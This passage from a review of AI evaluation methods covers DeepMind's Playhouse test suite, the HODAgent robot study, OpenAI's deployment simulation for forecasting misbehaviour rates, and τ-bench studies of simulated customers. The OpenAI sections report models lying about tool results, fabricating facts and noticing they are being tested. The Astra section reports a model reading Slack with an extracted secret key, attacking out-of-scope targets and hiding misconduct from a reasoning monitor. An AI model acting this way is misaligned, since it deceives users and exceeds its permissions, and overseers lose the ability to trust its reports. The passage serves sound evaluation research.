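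Live scores may be closer to the success rate that owners of a real household robot would experience, because owners would probably also learn what it can't do and stop asking. But fixed instructions remove this effect and measure ability better, so some of the disagreement behind the correlation of 0.81 may come from the live test rather than the suite.

### A partner who stands still

The suite's main weakness is that the setter does nothing after the agent takes over. The team chose this because the setter's later recorded actions are unlikely to make sense once the agent departs from the recording. The agent can still move around and handle objects, but it can't hold a conversation or hand an object to the setter.

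This matters even for simple requests. MIA sometimes asked clarifying questions, and the team's raters valued them. A follow-up paper, *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (November 2022), describes guidelines under which annotators should mark it as progress when a solver told to put the ball in the box asks whether that means the white or the red one. In the suite, nobody would answer. An agent that waited for a reply would run out of time, while one that guessed would sometimes be right, so the suite may favour guessing over asking.

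Abramson and colleagues suggest two remedies. One is to split a conversation into single turns, treat each as a separate scenario, and have annotators judge only the agent's next remark. Researchers evaluate conversational recommenders this way, and chat models too when they regenerate one reply in a recorded chat. The team doubted that single-turn scenarios would be realistic, because an agent might behave less appropriately once it was free to depart from the human's path. For example, an agent that asks a confusing question in a single-turn scenario never has to deal with the confusion that follows.

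The other remedy is to let a trained agent play the setter and respond to what the solver does. The team had already tested learned setters in *Imitating Interactive Intelligence*, which measured how often the coloured objects that setters mentioned were in the room. The objects were there 87% of the time for people and about 69% of the time for the main trained agent, though the checking program didn't always recognise people's colour words. A setter this unreliable would regularly mention objects that weren't there, and a solver might then fail because of the setter's mistake.

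Both remedies still require restoring the exact state of the world at the takeover point. The team had to build and maintain software for this, and the work grew as the Playhouse became more complex. Exact restoration is probably impossible outside a simulation, since nobody could return a real kitchen precisely to a recorded state 1,600 times for each agent.

Because the suite works offline and doesn't have to run in real time, the team could also test agents that were too slow to interact with people. The agent that ranked first on the suite, with 165 million parameters, was too large for live evaluation, so developers had no live score to confirm its ranking. The suite also didn't account for delays that a person using the agent would have noticed.

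### Harder scenarios and a different ranking

The November follow-up used human feedback to improve the agents. Annotators marked moments of progress and error in recordings, a model learned to predict their marks, and the agent practised to maximise the predicted approval. During practice, the simulator replayed a human setter's recorded behaviour from start to finish while the agent acted freely. The replayed setter moved and talked but couldn't react to the agent or answer its questions, as the paper acknowledges.

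The team also built a new suite of 162 scenarios, again with ten continuations each. They drew the scenarios at random from episodes in which people had tried to give the agent trouble. The retrained agent did significantly better on this suite than agents that had only imitated people, and it succeeded in 89% of live interactions, about 93% of the human rate. The skills it learned from replay with an unresponsive partner evidently carried over to real people, at least for short requests. A comparison agent trained on the scripted tasks did well on those tasks but poorly on the new suite, which supports the earlier worry about tests that developers can optimise for directly.

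In a smaller experiment in the same paper, the results depended heavily on the choice of scenarios. The team trained some solvers with replayed human setters and others with learned setters that generated new instructions. The two groups did equally well in live evaluation and on the original suite, but the solvers trained with learned setters did significantly worse on the new, harder suite. The team had suspected that the most challenging scenarios caused this gap, and the tie on the original suite fits that explanation. A developer using only the harder suite would have picked the replayed setters, even though live testers saw no difference.

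### A simulated user with fixed goals

In *HODAgent*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a responsive partner to evaluate software that controls a humanoid service robot. They tested it in simulated indoor spaces such as a car showroom, with 164 cases across 22 scenes. In each case, a visitor wants the robot to guide them to two or three places in a set order.

A language model plays the visitor, with one of four personas, such as a novice who needs guidance or a visitor in a hurry. Before each turn it receives the conversation so far, the robot's reported actions, the visible scene and the progress of the task, but not the robot's private plans. It can then make the next request, clarify something, ask for a summary of the route or end the visit, within the limits of the case.

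The model chooses what to say based on what has just happened, but it may not add, skip or replace goals. This prevents a struggling robot from getting an easier route, whereas a struggling agent in the Playhouse could get easier instructions. The design keeps the main benefit of frozen instructions but lets the visitor respond.

In 15 cases, the visitor tells the robot to stop while it is walking and later asks it to continue. A recording could play the word "stop" at a fixed time, but a faster robot might already have arrived by then. In one example, HODAgent stopped and waited, but a baseline agent kept walking to the destination. The baseline used ReAct, a common method in which a language model alternates between reasoning and acting. Both agents completed the route, so checking only their final position would have passed both.

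Chen and colleagues therefore score each case twice. A rule-based program checks the physical outcome and whether a final response was delivered, and a language model judges whether the robot served the visitor properly. HODAgent passed both checks in 84.8% of cases with one underlying model, compared with 75.0% for ReAct, and in 91.5% with another, compared with 72.6% for ReAct.

The responsive visitor makes the results harder to reproduce. The model that plays it samples its wording with some randomness (a temperature of 0.4), so a second run can produce a different conversation. If the model breaks the rules of the case, the system substitutes a fixed line. Chen and colleagues leave two checks to future work: repeating runs with different random seeds and comparing the judge with human ratings. The same model, qwen3.7-plus, plays both the visitor and the judge, so a blind spot in that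 model could affect both. DeepMind's suite had an unresponsive partner, but its team had measured the raters' accuracy and how well the suite's results agreed with those from live users.

Chen and colleagues also tested HODAgent on a physical robot. It passed 92% of trials that tested a single ability, 72% of those that combined several, and 63.3% of complete tasks. The tasks differed from the simulated ones and the robot had no map of its surroundings, so these trials can't show how well the simulated scores predict real performance. In one trial, a person told the approaching robot to stop, but 1.46 seconds later it started another 0.3-metre movement towards him because it was still processing his words.

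## OpenAI's deployment simulation: old conversations, new model

OpenAI's deployment simulation tests an unreleased chat model by having it continue old conversations. An evaluator cuts a conversation after one of the user's messages, and the new model writes only the next reply. DeepMind's suite also replayed a recording up to a takeover point, but it then let the agent act until time ran out. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe OpenAI's method in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (June 2026). They used it to forecast how often a new model would misbehave in ordinary use, then checked the forecasts against live conversations after release.

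### From old chats to a forecast

OpenAI also tests new models on "Challenging Prompts", real conversations that led earlier models to misbehave. Few users write similar prompts, so the failure rate on them does not predict the failure rate in ordinary use. Deployment simulation starts from a sample of ordinary conversations and has five steps.

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and throw away the rest.
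2. Have the new model write the next reply, in a setting as close as possible to the live product.
3. Run an automated audit over the replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, freeze the grading instructions, and record the share of replies that the grader flags in each category. These shares are the forecasts.
5. After release, run the same graders on live conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

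A language model, GPT-5 Thinking, does the grading and labels only the last reply of each conversation.

For a given category, let r(X → Y) be the rate at which model X misbehaves when it continues conversations from model Y's deployment, and let r(X) be X's rate in its own live use. For example, r(5.4 → 5.2) is GPT-5.4's rate when it continues GPT-5.2's conversations, and it serves as the forecast of r(5.4).

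Because the graders count misbehaviour reply by reply, the live rate is an average over single replies. If the simulated product were a perfect copy, r(5.4 → 5.4) would equal r(5.4) apart from sampling noise. The only error from cutting the loop would then come from using GPT-5.2's conversations in place of the ones GPT-5.4 will have. The test therefore needs only roughly the right mix of starting points, whereas a driving test has to get a whole chain of steps right.

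Williams and colleagues measure accuracy with the symmetric multiplicative error,

error = max(forecast / observed, observed / forecast).

A perfect forecast has an error of 1×. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the example of a true rate of 10 in 100,000, for which forecasts of 15 and 6.67 both have an error of 1.5×. To avoid dividing by zero, the team calculates the rate for K flags in N replies as (K + ½)/(N + 1), so no flags in 200,000 replies gives a rate of 0.25 per 100,000.

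### How the forecasts did

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from the deployments of GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2 and 5.4 between August 2025 and March 2026. All four models were "Thinking" versions, which reason in writing before they answer. For GPT-5.4, the team forecast 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concerned harmful content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and nine concerned the model's own conduct, such as lying about what its tools had returned. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

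The easiest test of a forecast is whether it correctly predicts that a rate will rise or fall. The Challenging Prompts cover nine kinds of banned content, and over three launches the rates for these changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of the 13, and the Challenging Prompts in 7. Three of the prompts' six misses were for extremism, where no model failed on any prompt, so the test showed no change, which counted as a miss. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the prompts in 7. For the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and the prompts 9 times, which is about as good as chance.

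Forecast and observed rates also had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, across 60 combinations of category and deployment. Some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others, so any sensible guess would produce a high correlation. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's rates. The median errors are also almost the same, at about 1.5× each.

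Here are some of the GPT-5.4 results, in flagged replies per 100,000.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, live | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, live | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.04× |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 | 1.2× |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 1.3× |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6× |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5× |
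| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5× |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21× |

The results did not support the team's main hypothesis, that the simulation would forecast better than an assumption of unchanged rates. The team scored each forecast by how improbable it made the observed counts (the binomial negative log-likelihood). The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. Randomly flipping the signs of the 20 score differences favoured the simulation at least as much as the real data did about two times in three (p = 0.66).

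A few categories determined this result. The score gives more weight to common behaviours, so the 2.5× miss on fabricated facts hurt the simulation's score more than the 21× miss on calculator hacking. Without fabricated facts, the simulation would have the better average, mostly because it predicted the threefold rise in lying about tools.

Williams and colleagues stress that the simulation had a smaller error than the "no change" forecast in 8 of the 11 categories whose live rates changed by at least 1.5×. These are the changes a developer most needs to know about. But selecting these categories favors the simulation, because the "no change" forecast was wrong by at least 1.5× in all of them, and nobody can identify them before release. Among the nine categories that changed less, the simulation had the smaller error in only three.

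Five of the 20 forecasts were off by more than a factor of two, and all five were too low. The error measure counts a forecast of half the true rate the same as a forecast of double, but a company deciding whether to release a model would much rather overestimate the rate than underestimate it.

### What "outcome-blinded" means

Williams and colleagues call their GPT-5.4 forecasts "outcome-blinded", which is a weaker claim than saying they made the forecasts before release. They publicly registered predictions on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new predictions on 20 April. These final forecasts concern conversations that had already taken place, between 12 and 26 March, but nobody on the team looked at the live results until 21 April.

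Because of the blinding, the team couldn't adjust the simulation until it matched the answers, but it could still have had other hints. By late April, people had been using GPT-5.4 for more than six weeks, and the company's staff may well have noticed how it tended to behave.

Blinding also does not cover what happens once the data are open. After seeing the live rates, the team found two mistakes in its registered inputs. A programming error had made the forecasts from Challenging Prompts worse than they should have been, and a copying error had put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. Both mistakes had made the simulation look better than it should have. Correcting them raised the p-value from 0.20 to 0.66 for the comparison with unchanged rates, and from 0.006 to 0.047 for the comparison with Challenging Prompts. Williams and colleagues say that the second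 result should no longer count as confirmatory. The March forecasts, the only ones made before release, were not significantly better than either alternative at the usual 5% level (p = 0.64 and 0.13).

The team deserves credit for reporting all this, since few readers would have caught either mistake. But the evidence that the simulation predicts rates better than simpler alternatives is weaker than the correlation of 0.91 suggests. The evidence that it can identify the direction of a large change is stronger, though mostly retrospective.

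### Why calculator hacking went wrong

Calculator hacking, which appeared with GPT-5.1, is when the model uses its web browser tool to do a calculation and behaves as though it had run a search. For GPT-5.4, the simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, well below GPT-5.2's live rate of 11.0. GPT-5.4's live rate was 35.2. The forecast amounts to about three flagged replies from roughly 200,000 old conversations. The live rate would have produced about 70, so chance can't explain the gap.

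A forecast can miss because the old conversations differ from the new ones, or because the simulated product differs from the real one. The team separated the two by running GPT-5.4 again, after its release, on conversations from its own deployment:

r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)]

The first bracket measures prefix shift, because only the conversations change while the model and the simulated product stay the same. The second compares a simulation of GPT-5.4's deployment with the actual deployment. Apart from noise, any difference comes from the simulated product, and Williams and colleagues call this difference environment fidelity error. The two errors can partly cancel. If the old conversations inflate a rate by half and the simulated product halves it, the forecast is only a quarter too low, although either error alone would put it off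 by half.

The largest errors came mainly from differences between the simulated environment and the live product. With a perfect copy of the product, the largest error would have been about 2.5×, so prefix shift can account for at most a factor of 2.5 in the calculator hacking error. The environment accounts for the remaining factor of eight or more. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was a difference in the sampling pipeline (the software that feeds conversations to the model and collects its replies), which they say they have since fixed. A behavior that depends on a browser tool is probably more sensitive to such differences than one like rudeness.

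OpenAI treats this as good news, because engineers can improve a simulated product more easily than they can predict what users will ask next. That seems right for this upgrade. But GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were similar products released months apart, so this was a fairly gentle test of prefix shift.

Which old conversations are used matters even when the models are similar. When the team compared misbehaviour rates week by week, the median variation within one model's deployment was larger than the median change from one model to the next. Changes to the hidden instructions OpenAI gives its models may explain part of this. The team had sampled from a long window to cover more situations, but now thinks using only the most recent conversations might have worked better.

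Calculator hacking also provides the only evidence that the audit in step 3 can find new kinds of misconduct. The team ran the audit on a simulation of GPT-5.1's deployment and concluded that it would have caught calculator hacking before release. This check was retrospective and covered only one fairly common behaviour. For GPT-5.4, the team predicted that no new kind of misconduct would occur in more than about 0.003% of replies, and an audit of about 700,000 live conversations found none. That conclusion assumes that the audit never misses a behaviour that appears at least ten times in the sample.

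### Can the model tell it is a test?

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. OpenAI reports that this has already affected the results of some alignment evaluations, which test whether a model acts as its developers intend.

Williams and colleagues gave transcripts written by GPT-5.2 to a separate copy of the same model and asked whether each came from real use or from an evaluation. The copy labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. In each of six groups of traditional evaluations, including coding and mathematics benchmarks, it labelled between 98.9% and 100% as tests. These were often recognisable from their format, such as an exam-style question or a request to save the answer in a file called solution.py. Most of the real conversations mislabelled as tests seem to have involved users trying out the model's abilities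 or asking for help with schoolwork.

GPT-5.2's written reasoning showed much the same pattern. It mentioned an alignment test in 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of simulated ones, but in 27% of runs in a set of tests for scheming (covertly pursuing aims the developers didn't intend). It also discussed how someone might grade or monitor the model in 0.12% of real conversations, 0.08% of simulated ones and 62% of the scheming test runs.

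This is the method's clearest success. Evaluators who write test cases by hand have to invent users, and models are evidently good at detecting invented ones. Real conversations contain users' actual typos, half-finished thoughts and odd requests. In this experiment, however, GPT-5.2 was continuing conversations from its own deployment. In a real forecast, the earlier replies come from another model, and the new model might detect that they differ from its own.

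### Inventing the answers of a coding agent's tools

In an ordinary chat, the old conversation contains most of what the new model needs. But a coding agent may call hundreds of tools in one turn to read files, run programs or send requests over a network, and each result depends on the state of other systems at that moment. OpenAI can't restore all those systems, and running an untested model on the live ones could cause the harm the test is meant to predict, which is also a risk in tests of web agents.

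The team therefore had a second language model invent the tools' responses. It tried this on about 120,000 recorded sessions in which OpenAI's own employees had used Codex, the company's coding agent. The tool simulator had four aids:

- the original session, so that it could return the recorded result when the new model made the same call, or a plausible variation when the call was similar;
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in a sealed container where the simulator could actually run commands;
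- a searchable database of tool calls and responses from other sessions, to show what real responses look like;
- read-only access to network services, to look up what a request would probably have returned.

Su and Healey's simulated user returned the recorded answer or nothing. OpenAI's tool simulator generates a response when the recording doesn't contain one, which keeps the session going but can introduce false information. The original session also becomes less useful the more the new model's actions differ from the old model's.

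To measure realism, the team showed a judge (GPT-5.4 with special instructions) the same opening followed by two endings, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. A judge that can't tell them apart would pick the simulated ending half the time. The judge picked it in 11.6% of cases without the aids and in 49.5% with all four. Each aid seemed to help on its own, and the benefits were cumulative.

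A result near 50% can mean a convincing simulation or a weak judge. The team tried to guard against this by improving the instructions for the simulator and the judge in turn, over eight rounds. But the simulator and the judge were both GPT-5.4, so they could share blind spots, like HODAgent's visitor and judge. In a second check, which didn't depend on spotting fakes, the team simulated GPT-5.4's coding sessions and compared the misbehaviour rates with those in the real sessions. OpenAI describes the two sets of rates as "just about, within error bars" of each other.

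### What one reply can't show

The new model writes one reply, and the simulation stops there. Williams and colleagues say that simulating further turns brought no meaningful improvement in preliminary experiments, but they give no figures. This is believable for rates counted per reply, because stopping early affects them only through prefix shift, which turned out to be modest. But it would be a mistake to extend the finding to whole conversations, because a model that slowly draws a lonely user into depending on it may write thirty replies that each look harmless. The forecast for replies that encourage emotional reliance was too low by a factor of three, though the simulated environment could also have caused that. Testing a whole conversation requires a simulated user to answer the model.

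The sample omits much of ChatGPT's use and all use through other products, including OpenAI's API and external use of Codex. The study excluded business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with file attachments, and users who had opted out of sharing data for model improvement. The live rates came from conversations filtered the same way, so the check after release can't show whether the forecasts hold for excluded uses, such as a company regularly processing contracts with the model.

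OpenAI says the method can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing at all in a simulation of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for this afterwards, much like the importance weighting in news recommendation. That would help only if someone knows which conversations are risky.

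The check in step 5 also can't detect errors the graders make consistently, because the same graders label the simulated and the live replies. If a grader misses half of all lies in both, the forecast can match the measured live rate perfectly even though the true rate is twice as high. OpenAI wrote the graders, ran the simulation, holds the private conversations and scored the results, so outsiders can read the registered predictions and redo the arithmetic but can't rerun the test.

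### Three-year-old conversations from the public

WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, may offer a way round the privacy problem. Its creators gave users free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the users agreed to the release of their anonymised chats. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4 write new final replies to 100,000 of these conversations. The resulting estimates had an average error of 2.44×, compared with 1.75× for estimates from recent private conversations. The WildChat estimates correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in a given category 63.9% of the time.

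WildChat can also serve as a harsher test of prefix shift than a single model upgrade, since people used chatbots differently in 2023. The old prompts worked surprisingly well for ordinary conversation but not for agent-like behaviour. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), a companion study by two of the same researchers, looked separately at six categories that matter most when a model uses tools or works through long tasks, such as lying about tools or falsely promising to work in the background. Prediction errors in these categories were about 37 times as large as in the rest. Two-thirds of the WildChat sample had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. No sampling scheme can make such conversations show how a model uses abilities that their users had never seen. The same would apply to OpenAI's private data if a new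 model changed what people ask for.

Sheahan and Carroll also ranked five OpenAI models within each category, once by WildChat rate and once by live rate. The rank correlation averaged 0.57 over 18 categories. This is clearly better than chance, but the WildChat ranking would still often have two neighbouring models in the wrong order.

Outside evaluators usually can't see a model's private reasoning either. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error in misconduct forecasts from 2.5× to 3.1× in the main study, a difference that could be due to chance. In the companion study, forecasts of concealed uncertainty lost the most accuracy. A reader can't easily tell an honest mistake from a bluff without seeing the model's reasoning.

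In a further experiment, Sheahan and Carroll collected replies to 10,000 WildChat prompts from 15 models made by four laboratories and had GPT-5.4 flag replies it judged misaligned. For the 11 models that had also been ranked using Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates long, high-stakes scenarios, the two rankings agreed almost perfectly (rank correlation 0.97). Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both rankings mostly reflect common failings, such as making things up or complying too readily, so the agreement may not mean that everyday chats reveal how a model behaves when the stakes are high. They also worry that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI models. They got nearly the same order when they repeated the ranking with o3 as the judge, but o3 is also an OpenAI model.

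### Later use in system cards

OpenAI's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with each major model, show how the method has fared in routine use. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), from April, called the forecasts "still experimental" and warned of sometimes significant biases. By July the company was more confident. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol, then the flagship, would produce about as much banned content as GPT-5.5, except for a 40% rise in sexual content and a roughly 40% fall in harmful replies about mental health. When OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5's deployment with GPT-5.5 itself, the median error was down to 1.2×, but this figure covers only the simulated product and leaves out prefix shift.

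The July card should also have shown how the April forecasts turned out. This check is step 5, and without it a forecast is just another test score. OpenAI skipped it in the first full cycle after the study, and says the simulation had changed too much since April for a fair check. The harassment forecast, for example, fell from 56 per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.5 in April to 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol in July, yet the July card reports no significant difference between the two models in that category. Most of the drop must therefore come from changes in the measurement or in the traffic.

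The simulations have at least produced results that OpenAI had no commercial reason to want. Many of the July card's reports of the model overstepping its instructions came from deployment simulation, as the news site Transformer noted in *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) used the tool simulator on 54,218 internal Codex tasks. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without asking, and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73 on the same tasks. In one case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it extracted a secret key from a running service and used the key to read Slack messages. The gap between the models is too large to be chance, but it might overstate the improvement, because Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the simulated sessions, compared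 with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. The judge, now GPT-5.6 Sol, also picked the simulated session as the real one only 42.6% of the time.

OpenAI repeated the comparison without the sessions in which either model had voiced such suspicions and found a slightly larger improvement, of 57%. This check addresses only the suspicions that the models wrote down. The card also reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to reveal misconduct in its written reasoning. The monitor relied on that reasoning to flag misbehaviour, so some of the drop in flags could be misbehaviour that it missed.

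The same card describes tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, which put Astra in simulated hacking challenges where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. Employees' ordinary coding sessions almost never give a model that opportunity, so sampling more of them would have been unlikely to reveal this behavior.

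## Customer service and medical advice: simulated users against real people

OpenAI's deployment simulation ends after one reply, so it doesn't need to predict what the user would say next. Testing a customer service agent requires a longer conversation. To help a customer return an air purifier, the agent has to find out who the customer is, look up the order, check the shop's rules and ask where to send the refund, and each step depends on the customer's last answer. Evaluators usually have a user simulator play the customer. In 2026, two research teams had people play that role on the same tasks and measured how much the results changed.

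### A customer with hidden instructions

Both teams used τ-bench (tau-bench), which Yao, Shinn and colleagues at the AI company Sierra introduced in *τ-bench* (2024). A language model plays the customer of an online shop or an airline, following written instructions that describe who the customer is and what she wants. The agent can't see these instructions. It receives the company's policy and tools for looking up or changing database records. The retail version has 500 customers, 50 products, 1,000 orders and 15 tools, seven of which can change the records, according to *CAST* (2026), a paper on training such agents. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the one the correct actions would have produced.

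The agent's actions change an actual database, so the tools' output doesn't have to be made up. OpenAI's simulator did make it up for coding sessions. The simulated customer also responds to the agent, whereas DeepMind's setter stood still once the agent took over. Whether the simulated customer responds as a real person would is still an open question.

The program checks the database, not the exact wording, so an agent can reach the right result by any route. But each task must have a single right result, so the simulated customer must follow its instructions. If the instructions call for a refund to PayPal and the customer accepts a gift card instead, the agent fails even though it did what the customer asked.

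### Succeeding every time

A shop that gets thousands of similar requests needs an agent that handles them correctly every time. Yao and colleagues therefore proposed pass^k, the probability that k independent attempts at the same task all succeed, averaged over the tasks. If an evaluator runs a task n times and c attempts succeed, the estimate for that task is

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The ratio is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain no failure.

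Suppose an agent attempts a task eight times and succeeds six times. Its pass^1 is 6/8, or 0.75. Of the 28 possible pairs of attempts, 15 contain only successes, so its pass^2 is about 0.54. Its pass^4 is 15/70, or about 0.21, and its pass^8 is zero.

Averaged over many tasks, pass^k can distinguish agents that have the same success rate on a single attempt. An agent that always completes six tasks out of ten and never completes the other four has a pass^1 and a pass^4 of 0.6. An agent with a 60% chance on every task has the same pass^1, but its pass^4 is only 0.13. In the original experiments, Yao and colleagues found that GPT-4o completed fewer than half of the tasks and had a pass^8 below 25% in retail. *SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts the test to Southeast Asian languages, divides pass^3 by pass^1 to measure an agent's consistency separately from its average success.

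The measure also counts the simulated customer's mistakes against the agent. If the simulated customer departs from its instructions in 5% of conversations, and this always causes the task to fail, even a flawless agent would have a pass^8 of only 0.95⁸, or about 0.66.

### Participants in four countries

For *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play the customer in τ-bench's retail tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent. They first ran each task five times with GPT-4o playing both roles, and sorted the tasks into six levels by number of successes, from zero to five. They then picked three tasks from each level. Eight groups of about 40 people and one group of 22 took part, and each person attempted four of the 18 tasks.

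This selection means that the agent's average success rate with simulated customers was 50%. With American participants it was 45.2%. The difference is small because larger errors in opposite directions partly cancel. On tasks where the agent always failed with the simulated customer, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with Americans. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time with the simulated customer, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time with Americans. Seshadri and colleagues therefore averaged the absolute gaps at each simulated success rate, weighted by the number of conversations. This calibration error was 15.1 percentage points.

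Some of the error at the extremes probably comes from how the researchers sorted the tasks. An agent that completes a task 30% of the time has a 17% chance of failing five times in a row, which would put the task in the lowest level. Later attempts at that task would succeed more than 0% of the time, whether the customer was real or simulated. Chance can't easily explain the gap at the 60% level. GPT-4o averaged about 68% over all the retail tasks, so later attempts at the tasks in this level should have succeeded slightly more than 60% of the time. However, each level contains only three tasks, so one odd task could account for much of a gap.

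The errors also varied with dialect. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white speakers of Standard American English, and the calibration error was 11.7 points. With Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, it succeeded 39.4% of the time and the error was 20.3 points. The simulated average of 50% was close to the first success rate but more than ten points above the second. The difference in success between the two groups remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was largest among people aged 55 and over, at 52.1% against 33.4%, although the second figure comes from only 22 people.

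Participants from India, Kenya and Nigeria were all between 18 and 34. The agent's success rates with them ranged from 43.5% to 46.2%, and the differences between countries were not statistically significant. Calibration errors for these groups were between 15.6 and 18.9 points, compared with 13.0 for Standard American English speakers in the same age range.

Changing the model that plays the customer also changes the score. Across all 115 retail tasks, the same GPT-4o agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Researchers use different customer models (*SEATauBench*, for instance, uses a Qwen model), so two published scores can differ by several points for reasons unrelated to the agents.

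Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people, matched for difficulty, and judged who was at fault. They blamed the agent alone for 49% of the failures with simulated customers and about 24% of the failures with people, and blamed the customer for 40% and 62% respectively. A developer who studied only the failures with simulated customers would concentrate on the agent's execution and might overlook how badly it copes when a customer misunderstands or leaves something out.

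The 62% probably overstates how often real customers would cause a failure. A participant who forgets part of a written brief fails the task, but a real customer returning her own air purifier knows what she wants. The simulated customer alone caused 40% of the failures for which the agent lost marks, which is also a problem for the benchmark.

### Thirty-one simulators and 451 people

The second comparison covered the whole benchmark of 115 retail and 50 airline tasks. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people in the United States to play the customer, with three people for each task. They then had each of 31 language models play the customer on the same tasks. The agent was GPT-5.2, a much newer model than GPT-4o.

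The agent succeeded in 63.6% of the conversations with people. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose models that simulated users, up to 77.8%. The gap matters more for pass^k. If every task had the same chance of success, pass^4 would be 0.16 at a success rate of 63.6% and 0.37 at 77.8%.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the higher rates to simulated customers making the agent's job too easy. In one task, GPT-4o and a participant each played a man who wanted to return an air purifier. The agent asked for his name, ZIP code and order number. GPT-4o gave the first two in a full sentence, said it didn't remember the third, and finished in three turns. The participant typed just the name and ZIP code, ran into a login error, couldn't say which order it was, and needed eight turns. Across all tasks, 29% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's.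 People were also more likely to lose patience when something went wrong, while the models tended to politely suggest trying something else.

In *Lost in Simulation*, simulated customers likewise used polite expressions about twice as often as people did (in 39% of their turns, against 20%), and they asked questions about twice as often. Their messages were about as long as people's, however, so the difference in length doesn't appear in every setup.

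To compare the 31 models, Zhou and colleagues scored each kind of behaviour from 0 to 100 with the formula

2 × min(M, H) / (M + H) × 100

where M is the model's rate and H is the rate among people. For example, GPT-4o used polite expressions in 49.0% of its turns and people did so in 15.3% of theirs, which gives a score of 48. The overall index averages four groups of behaviour with two further scores. One measures how well success rates match people's on easy and hard tasks, and the other how well the model's ratings of the agent match people's ratings. The best model, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. Outside the GPT family, stronger models were not reliably better simulators.

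A model can sound unlike a person and still produce about the right success rates. GPT-4o had one of the lowest style scores, 31.5, but its calibration error of 9.6 points was the smallest of the 16 simulators in the paper's main table, and nearly as small as the 8.1 points between groups of people. An evaluator who wants success rates should therefore check them directly rather than infer their accuracy from how human a simulator sounds.

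A simulator that produces a lower success rate isn't necessarily more realistic, either. Four models trained to imitate users or sound human all produced lower rates than people did, but Zhou and colleagues think this was because the models followed their instructions badly.

Better instructions don't easily fix the problem either. On 50 tasks, the researchers told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration. Its politeness moved towards the human level, but it became too hesitant. Its overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and its calibration error rose from 18 points to 29. Seshadri and colleagues had more success with a narrower instruction to limit politeness, which reduced the error for some of the worst-matched groups. *CAST* describes the τ-trait benchmark, which gives its simulated customers a range of personas, but these may not occur in the same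 proportions as they do among real customers.

Participants considered the task a success in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the database check, and a failure or only a partial success in 33% of those that passed. Some of this disagreement is expected. A customer can't see that the agent changed the wrong record, and an agent that correctly refuses a request the policy forbids can pass the check and still disappoint the customer. The version of τ-bench used here also contained faulty tasks, some of which later versions have corrected. Those faults affect the absolute scores, but they do so for both people and simulators.

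Neither study had people test more than one agent, so the studies can show that simulated customers give the wrong success rates, but not whether those rates rank agents correctly.

### Building a user from a recorded session

The customers in τ-bench are fictional, but evaluators who have logs can build a simulated user from a real one. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026; a different Zhou from the one cited earlier) did this with sessions in which people had worked with agents to make web apps, games, designs and other products. The method has four steps.

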